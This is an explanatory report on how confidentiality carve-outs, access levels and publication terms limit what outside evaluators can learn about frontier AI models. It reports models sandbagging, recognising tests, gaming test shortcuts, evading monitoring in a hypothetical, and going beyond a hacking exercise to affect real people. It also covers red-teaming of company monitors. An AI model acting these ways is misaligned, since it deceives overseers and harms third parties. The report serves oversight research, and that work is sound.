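# How confidentiality limits what outside evaluators of AI models can find

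## What do outside evaluators do, and what is kept from them?

An external evaluator of AI is a private or government group outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its claims about their safety. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangers, but they also earn money from releasing them, so governments, customers and the public have good reason to want a second opinion.

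Outside evaluators need the company's cooperation because an unreleased model runs only on computers the company controls, and the records of its training and testing are private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. (Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, which stand to gain from better access.) When a company does share more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it has a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. A confidentiality carve-out is a contract term, law or practice that keeps information from the evaluator or out of the evaluator's published report. The damage it does depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out.

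### The evaluators and their three jobs

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that started as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio among the company's evaluators, along with METR and the consultancy Accenture.

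The British and American governments have their own evaluators. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, and America's is a division of the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British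 counterpart's. In September 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Outside evaluators are most familiar for testing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could break into computer networks on its own. Much of this work is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. An evaluator who does this badly will underrate the model. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used a suite of software tasks that measures a model's "time horizon". This is roughly how many hours a skilled human would need for the longest tasks that the model can finish half the time.

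Testing for deception and other misaligned behaviour is harder because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). Apollo raised the concern that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in the tests, may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators also examine the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

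Evaluators also check the company's own safety argument, the written case that runs from test results to a conclusion such as "the risk is low". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes this as tracing each inference and looking for familiar mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. These checks can lead evaluators to disagree with the company. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Forum cautions that such reviews rely on documents, which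 describe the safeguards a company designed, and these may differ from the ones it runs.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. The company can make this access more useful by changing which model the evaluator tests. For example, if the ordinary version refuses a question about pathogens, a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse, will show whether the model knows the answer. But nobody can try every input, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and luck. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour.

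Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives the right one-word answer to a question 2% of the time, an evaluator who samples twenty answers has only about a one in three chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the 2% directly. This matters because a determined attacker can ask the question a few hundred times.

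A model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is better treated as grey-box, because it is inside information that the company has to decide to share. Companies often hide it from ordinary users or show them a summary, and the full version can reveal that a model chose to fail a task it could have done. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box, presumably because it is still text that the model produces.

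White-box access lets an evaluator work with a model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. The evaluator may get these directly or through a controlled interface. One use of this access is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as lying from the activations. A probe may detect a lie that seems sincere in the model's text.

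Non-model access covers everything around the model, including training information, logs, internal test results, documents and conversations with staff. Brundage and colleagues add records of how the company divides its computing power and makes its decisions. This access lets outside evaluators learn what the company already knows, such as whether its own testers got a much more alarming result. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but METR has to take the company's word for it.

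Real arrangements mix these kinds of access. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide for its coding-agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire. This gave METR black-box access, some grey-box access and a little non-model access, but nothing that counts as white-box access.

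### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to put such arrangements on a common scale. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, which people often conflate. Information is divided into four types: training data, the set-up in which the company deploys the model, internal evaluations, and safety measures. They then combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

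| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, chain of thought, and the option to switch off safety filters | Minimal for the most part: system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), topics left out of the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
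| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Adds test methods and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, direct access to the filters, and further training towards any objective the evaluator chooses | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

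They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities, while AL3 suits cases where the release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the time specified even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, when the paper came out, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private. The evidence that white-box methods find more comes from models whose weights anyone can download. This evidence is decent because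 the techniques should carry over, but nobody had yet shown the same gain in a real evaluation of a closed model.

The three dimensions can partly make up for one another. Access to word probabilities, for instance, saves time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But internal documents help little when a team has only five days to read them and test the model. And even an evaluator who has the entire training set may find it very hard to detect a backdoor through black-box testing.

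The scale deals only with dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator looking for deception may need a different mix of access. It relies on what companies and evaluators have made public about their arrangements, and it doesn't cover what evaluators are allowed to say after the evaluation.

### Why companies hold things back

Companies have four main reasons for secrecy. The first is to protect trade secrets. Details of training methods and computing power would help competitors, and Anthropic describes both as commercially sensitive. The second is to prevent theft of the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model itself, and deeper access can give a thief more to exploit. Third, some information is hazardous in itself, such as a transcript in which a model gives real help with a pathogen, or a list of ways to get past its filters. The fourth is to protect users' privacy, because usage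 logs contain their conversations.

These concerns are all reasonable. How serious they are depends largely on how the company gives access, and Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary safeguards can probably handle them. Evaluators also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. Evaluators are still targets. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes that no sensitive information got out.

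The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This limit is probably reasonable for a narrow task, such as re-running one test. But it requires someone, usually the company, to decide in advance what is necessary, and an evaluator looking for a problem that nobody has noticed yet can't say beforehand which document will matter.

### Three kinds of limit

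Every limit on an external evaluator restricts one of three things: what the evaluator may see, how they may work, or what they may publish. Limits on what they may see cover all four kinds of access. Limits on how they may work can set how many days they have, which questions they study, and whether company staff watch.

Companies that give evaluators generous access can still place tight limits on what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that evidence had been removed. That disclosure amounts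 to a redaction statement, a published note on whether a company took anything out and whether the conclusions depend on it. A redaction statement can also reassure readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report itself flagged.

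An invented case shows how each kind of limit can hide the same problem. A company has a model that can take over a poorly defended office network without human help. It succeeds only with a particular set of tools that the company's engineers use, and then in only about one attempt in thirty. The engineers' logs record one success. Three teams of evaluators look for problems of this kind.

Anna's team has plenty of time and may publish anything, but it can't see the logs and nobody tells it about the tools. It tests the model for two months without the tools. The attack never works, and the team reports that it found no such ability.

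Ben's team has the logs and the tools, and it may publish anything. It has five days, enough for ten attempts. All ten fail, which had about a 71% chance of happening. Ben suspects that the model could repeat the success in the logs, but an engineer gave the model some help that time, so he reports that his team could not reproduce it.

Carla's team has the logs, the tools and two months. It sees the attack work several times and writes it up. The company removes the passage on the grounds that it would help criminals, which may well be true. The published report mentions that the team tested the model's hacking skills but leaves out what it found.

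A member of the public who reads all three reports won't learn that there is a working attack, but Carla knows about it. She can press the company to fix the problem before release, and if her contract allows a redaction statement, she can warn readers that something important is missing. Ben can at least ask for more time, while Anna doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

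## What do agreements between AI companies and evaluators allow?

Each of the three teams in the invented case worked under an agreement with the company that determined what the team could find or report. Real agreements are mostly private contracts, so the public learns about them from company announcements, press reports and the notices that evaluators attach to their publications. The terms changed most in autumn 2026, when evaluators began to move into the companies' offices.

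### From silence to summaries

The earliest arrangements let evaluators tell the public almost nothing. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center. METR also tested Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to regard either exercise as an audit. It did the work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what it learned secret, and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release, and METR didn't have enough access to evaluate the models properly.

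An NDA can also make people careful about trivial things. Anthropic once said that it had to provide a lot of engineering support to work with METR. A commenter on the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who had evidently been on the evaluators' side of the work, explained that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, so it struggled to keep the model running, and that the contacts at both organizations kept changing. The commenter prefaced this explanation with "I think without breaking NDA". The same person proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

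By 2025, more of evaluators' findings were reaching the public, often through a company's own documents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. OpenAI gave evaluators a good deal of freedom in the testing itself. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, this work covered scheming, hacking and planning laboratory experiments, among other things.

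METR also published under its own name. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each place where a conclusion relied on this private evidence. For its report on four companies in early 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR wrote the public version.

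### The promises of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

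Anthropic and OpenAI also made promises about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker, since a company could keep it without giving anyone inside access.

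On September 18, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluation partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and its evaluators would therefore have to settle those questions in each contract.

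An open letter that month set out conditions for embedded evaluators, and two research groups published their own proposals for standards. One was GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose first author, Jacob Charnock, also led the work on access levels. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems. The assessments would cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned its models are.

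Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. For example, an evaluator testing a company's claim that its monitoring catches sabotage attempts would need whatever access could disprove it. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

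In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She points out that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This matters for contracts because many of them treat conclusions and evidence differently. If experts disagree about how to draw conclusions from the evidence, an evaluator allowed to publish only its conclusions is asking readers to trust its judgement.

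### The argument over publication

In the negotiations that followed the pledges, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, Reuters reported on October 13. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, how much AI speeds up a company's own research is relevant to safety and would also be useful for a competitor to know.

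Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. People who leak details of a negotiation often have a stake in it, so their account needs some caution, but the companies' replies support much of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, while firms new to the work must let Anthropic check and approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell readers about any large cuts.

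METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14, and Anthropic announced the next day that six METR staff had begun working with employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms as the companies have described them.

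| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators, such as Accenture and SecureBio | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 15, 2026 | Accenture on September 18; the difference from METR's terms on October 15 | November 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, with use of internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
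| Right to publish | METR publishes its own risk assessments | More limited than METR's | Each group publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require redactions but has no veto | Reviews and signs off reports from firms new to its models | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of groups but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. He says they may still satisfy the White House Accord, the promise OpenAI cited. He hopes this first phase of OpenAI's programme will lead to something closer to the pledge.

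Evaluators' terms differ at least as much within Anthropic's own programme. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's". A month later, METR had that access but the others had less. Anthropic may also have had to approve an evaluator's report, so readers need to know which "independent evaluator" examined Claude.

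### What each term permits

All these arrangements still require some non-disclosure, even where an evaluator has broad rights to publish. This can stop people within the same organisation from sharing information with one another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model's abilities, its testing timetable, or even which developer it belongs to. This makes leaks less likely, but it probably also means that fewer colleagues can check the work for mistakes.

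These agreements' publication terms sound similar but give the company quite different powers. Suppose an evaluator's draft reports that a model evaded the company's monitoring in 12 of 100 attempts by splitting its code across several files.

- If the company has a right to review the draft, it can point out that four of the 12 attempts ran against an outdated monitor. The evaluator decides whether to change the number.
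- If it has a redaction right, it can remove the part about splitting the code, or the whole finding, and the evaluator publishes the rest.
- If it has a right of approval, it can hold back the entire report until it likes what it reads.
- If it can delay publication, readers eventually get everything, but perhaps after the company has released the model.

Letting a company review a draft without the power to block it does little harm and catches errors. Requiring the company's approval to publish is far more dangerous because the company can use it to bargain over conclusions as well as secrets. OpenAI had this power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has it over reports from new firms. Anthropic's reason is that these firms are still learning how its models work. That is a decent argument for reviewing their drafts but a weaker one for being able to block them, since an inexperienced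 evaluator could publish the company's objections next to its own findings.

Companies and the more established evaluators seem to have settled on letting the company redact findings, but the scope of that right matters a great deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes it as covering "certain sensitive findings". METR describes a broader right in the notice on its November review of Anthropic's risk report, under which Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so on paper the company could remove almost all of the evidence, and its heavy cuts to METR's other November report fell within its rights.

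In return, METR keeps the right to publish a redaction statement, as it set out in October. The statement prevents a redacted report from passing as a complete one, but it doesn't give anyone else access to the evidence. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version of the second report, Anthropic declined. On December 4, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for a copy in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

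OpenAI's new agreements let it ask evaluators to delay publishing a report. If the report is meant to inform a decision, a delay can matter as much as removing material from it. A request is milder than a right to impose a delay, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Delay is useful when a report describes a way around a safeguard, because the company needs time to fix the problem before criminals read about it. A fixed maximum delay would allow for this and stop the company from holding a report back until people have lost interest.

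An agreement's scope limits which questions an evaluator may pursue. Each of the four groups at OpenAI works within a scope agreed beforehand. Evaluators sometimes want a narrow scope, because a small team does better work on one problem than on ten. But a strict agreement could keep them from investigating a problem they find outside that scope. For example, an evaluator studying how well OpenAI monitors its agents might notice that one of them has permissions it shouldn't have, and be unable to look further. GovAI's proposal for an escalation route would help, provided that the route covers problems the parties didn't foresee.

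According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked on site, though Reuters did not report this as a settled term. The stated purpose is to prevent leaks, but an observer also learns which documents interest the evaluators and what they suspect. Employees may also be less frank when a colleague is listening. Logging which files the evaluators open and copy would guard against theft with less of this effect, although the company could still see where they had looked.

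The companies also considered banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, with the ban applying either to the person or to their whole organisation. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither can have insisted on a ban on whole organisations, at least for METR. That was fortunate, because there are few qualified evaluators and much of their value comes from comparing companies. METR could not have written its report on four companies if working with one had barred it from working with the other three. A ban on individuals does less harm, but it still prevents the person who found a flaw at one company from checking for it at the next.

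Payment varies more than any other term. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it does use the companies' models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens". Anthropic is paying Accenture, though The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic, in announcing the arrangement, said evaluation should not work this way. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times the budget of the American government's testing centre. That much money could train many evaluators, but it could also make Anthropic a very large customer of the evaluators who are supposed to judge it.

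### Is access a real check if the company can revoke it?

All of these terms depend on the company remaining willing to have evaluators. OpenAI signed its agreements voluntarily, as Mowshowitz notes. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the contract or choose a friendlier evaluator next time. It may never need to do either, because an evaluator who fears losing access might soften a conclusion before the company reads the draft. Readers would not learn of that change from a redaction statement.

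SE Gyges makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), as part of a broader attack on METR's independence. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, so a bank cannot opt out of their oversight. METR has no such authority, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

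Gyges considers METR's personal ties to the industry a more serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points to METR's funding. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR grew and a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

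METR's published policies address some of this criticism, though METR did not write them as a reply to Gyges. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Its funding rules bar money from AI companies and their employees, but they don't obviously bar money from a foundation whose donors hold shares in one, so Gyges's points about indirect funding and free tokens still apply. Anthropic lists among its criteria for evaluators that they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But anyone who tests an unreleased model depends on its owner for access, and METR also uses companies' tokens for its research and engineering.

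The complaint about staffing is now less convincing. Gyges put METR at about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubted that more than a handful did relevant work. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and a month later six of them were at Anthropic. Six people are still far too few to watch everything the company does, but they may be enough to investigate a few well-chosen claims, which is closer to what Apollo Research has in mind for embedded evaluators.

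Anthropic's defence of embedded evaluators is more modest than the comparison with banks. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own accountability but "help to make it more verifiable". On this view, evaluators supply evidence that others have to act on. Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but METR's presence can still be useful, because governments, customers and Anthropic's own staff can use what METR publishes.

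METR's behaviour since the essay also counts in its favour. While its access still depended on Anthropic's goodwill, it published its disagreement over the early warning threshold and disclosed Anthropic's heavy redactions. Both were awkward to publish about the company hosting it, though the two agreed that the overall risk was low. An embedded evaluator will face a harder test when it concludes that the risk is high and the company disagrees.

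## Which limits can hide a dangerous capability?

A model that breaks into a computer network once has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have had poor tools, too little time or a filter that stopped it halfway. Evaluators therefore treat a test score as a lower bound on ability, since the model may be able to do a good deal more.

The successes do have to be real. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the case to show why evaluators should read samples of a model's work. Limits on access usually cause the opposite error by lowering the score, and nobody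 can tell from the score by how much.

### Tools, filters and versions

An AI agent works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, records what it has done and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of a long session. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. A small token budget can also hide a capability. Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so even that score was a lower bound.

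Better tools don't always improve a model's results. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post from April 2026, argued that METR had been underestimating the best models because it didn't test them with Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. According to a later correction to the post, METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant difference. The gain probably depends on the task, and evaluators can only find out by testing models both with and without these agents.

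Safety filters lower scores even on harmless work. Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, and puts stricter filters on Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own figures, the filters against hacking lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, though the tasks involved no hacking. The gap should be much larger on real hacking tasks, which the filters are meant to stop. To measure what the model itself can do, evaluators need the filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute had them off for its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5.

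Removing a model's trained habit of refusing is less straightforward. For its biological tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave testers a helpful-only version. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it suspects this version had somewhat worse scientific weaknesses than the ordinary one, which modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the results. Evaluators are better off with both versions. The ordinary one may refuse and the helpful-only one may be slightly less capable, but if either can do a task, the model has that capability.

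Evaluators may also receive an earlier version than the one the company releases. Alexander Barry, commenting on an online forum, noted that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was notably less capable than the version Anthropic released on April 7, 2026. Testing early gives the company time to act on what evaluators find, but training continues after the test, and the finished model may pass tests that the earlier version failed. Re-running the few hardest tasks on the final version would catch most of these changes with little extra work.

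Hiding the chain of thought makes a low score much harder to interpret, though it doesn't change the score itself. If a model fails because it got stuck on a broken tool, an evaluator who sees only the wrong answer may record a zero instead of repairing the tool and trying again.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in a fraction *p* of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the evaluators see at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

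If evaluators see no successes in *n* attempts, they can still work out how capable the model might be. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the true success rate.

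| Attempts | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 success at least once | Upper bound on the success rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | about 10% |
| 300 | 26% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 0.1% |

A model that fails three hundred times in a row could still have a success rate of one in a hundred. How reassuring a low success rate is depends on what each attempt costs. If an attempt costs an attacker $5 and one in a thousand works, a success costs $5,000 on average, which is cheap for a break-in at a bank. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

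A small number of test runs can reveal a problem that occurs often but may miss a rare one. In nine of 43 runs in the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, five runs would have had about a 69% chance of revealing the problem. If the model had done this in only one in 200 runs on average, 43 runs would still have had about an 80% chance of missing it.

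Making many attempts at a long task is impractical. At 100 million tokens each, 3,000 attempts would use 300 billion tokens. Evaluators have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones, and either choice can miss a dangerous capability. Those who work through a company's public service may not have that choice. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast these evaluators can send requests may prevent statistically significant results.

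Even 3,000 failed attempts provide little evidence about conditions that nobody tried. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do, so repeating a bad prompt mostly measures how well that prompt works. Raising the success rate, *p*, is often more useful than raising the number of attempts, *n*. If a better tool raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, evaluators need about 60 attempts, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a success. A company that allows many attempts but withholds its best tools is therefore giving evaluators less help than it appears to.

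### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

METR's pre-release evaluations show how these limits combine. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's o3 with a cap of 2 million tokens, a fiftieth of the largest budget in the British hacking tests. Lucas Sato of METR said the team had meant the cap to be high enough not to matter, because agents then seemed to stop improving early, but he acknowledged that it might be out of date. OpenAI says METR has used the models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, the next major model, which suggests it tested o3 without them.

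For GPT-5, also in 2025, METR had those traces and an "assurance checklist" in addition to its tests. These let it draw a much stronger conclusion than a time horizon alone could support, covering near-future models as well as GPT-5. METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and surviving outside human control.

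By September 2026, the balance of evidence had changed. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with visible reasoning. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how the company's models affect its research. METR's own tests were a supplement. It used three:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition in AI research.
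- Sunlight, which asks an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of problems in conceptual reasoning.

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the speedrun, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level on the other two tasks, which require more judgement. METR concluded that it was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

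METR declined to say whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's safety policies. It also didn't estimate how much the model would speed up researchers. It didn't assess how Anthropic calculates such estimates either, although it suspected that staff had overestimated the benefit of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. METR said these questions were outside its scope, which was to collect evidence about capabilities. With ten days and three tests, it could hardly have done much more. METR also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's ability. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the evidence about that limit, which is what they most want to know.

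METR (2026) reported in June that it had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on its ability. METR said that a more confident assessment would need "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

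More days would not have been enough, because a test that a model can nearly finish can't show how much further its abilities go. The Decoder reported earlier in 2026 that METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure. As models approach the limits of the available tests, evaluators depend more on what the company has seen the model do in daily use, so withholding that information harms outside evaluation more than it would have in 2025.

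Anthropic's next two models followed the same pattern. METR (2026) again had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and again did not check the company's thresholds. It also said its summary did not assess whether the model was aligned. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked from an early snapshot and recorded its observations on September 23. When the observations came out in November, METR directed readers to a later assessment it had made with much more internal information.

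### When the model holds back

All these limits can hide a capability even when the model is doing its best. Sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose, makes them worse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI Security Institute, set two teams against each other in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to test whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model.

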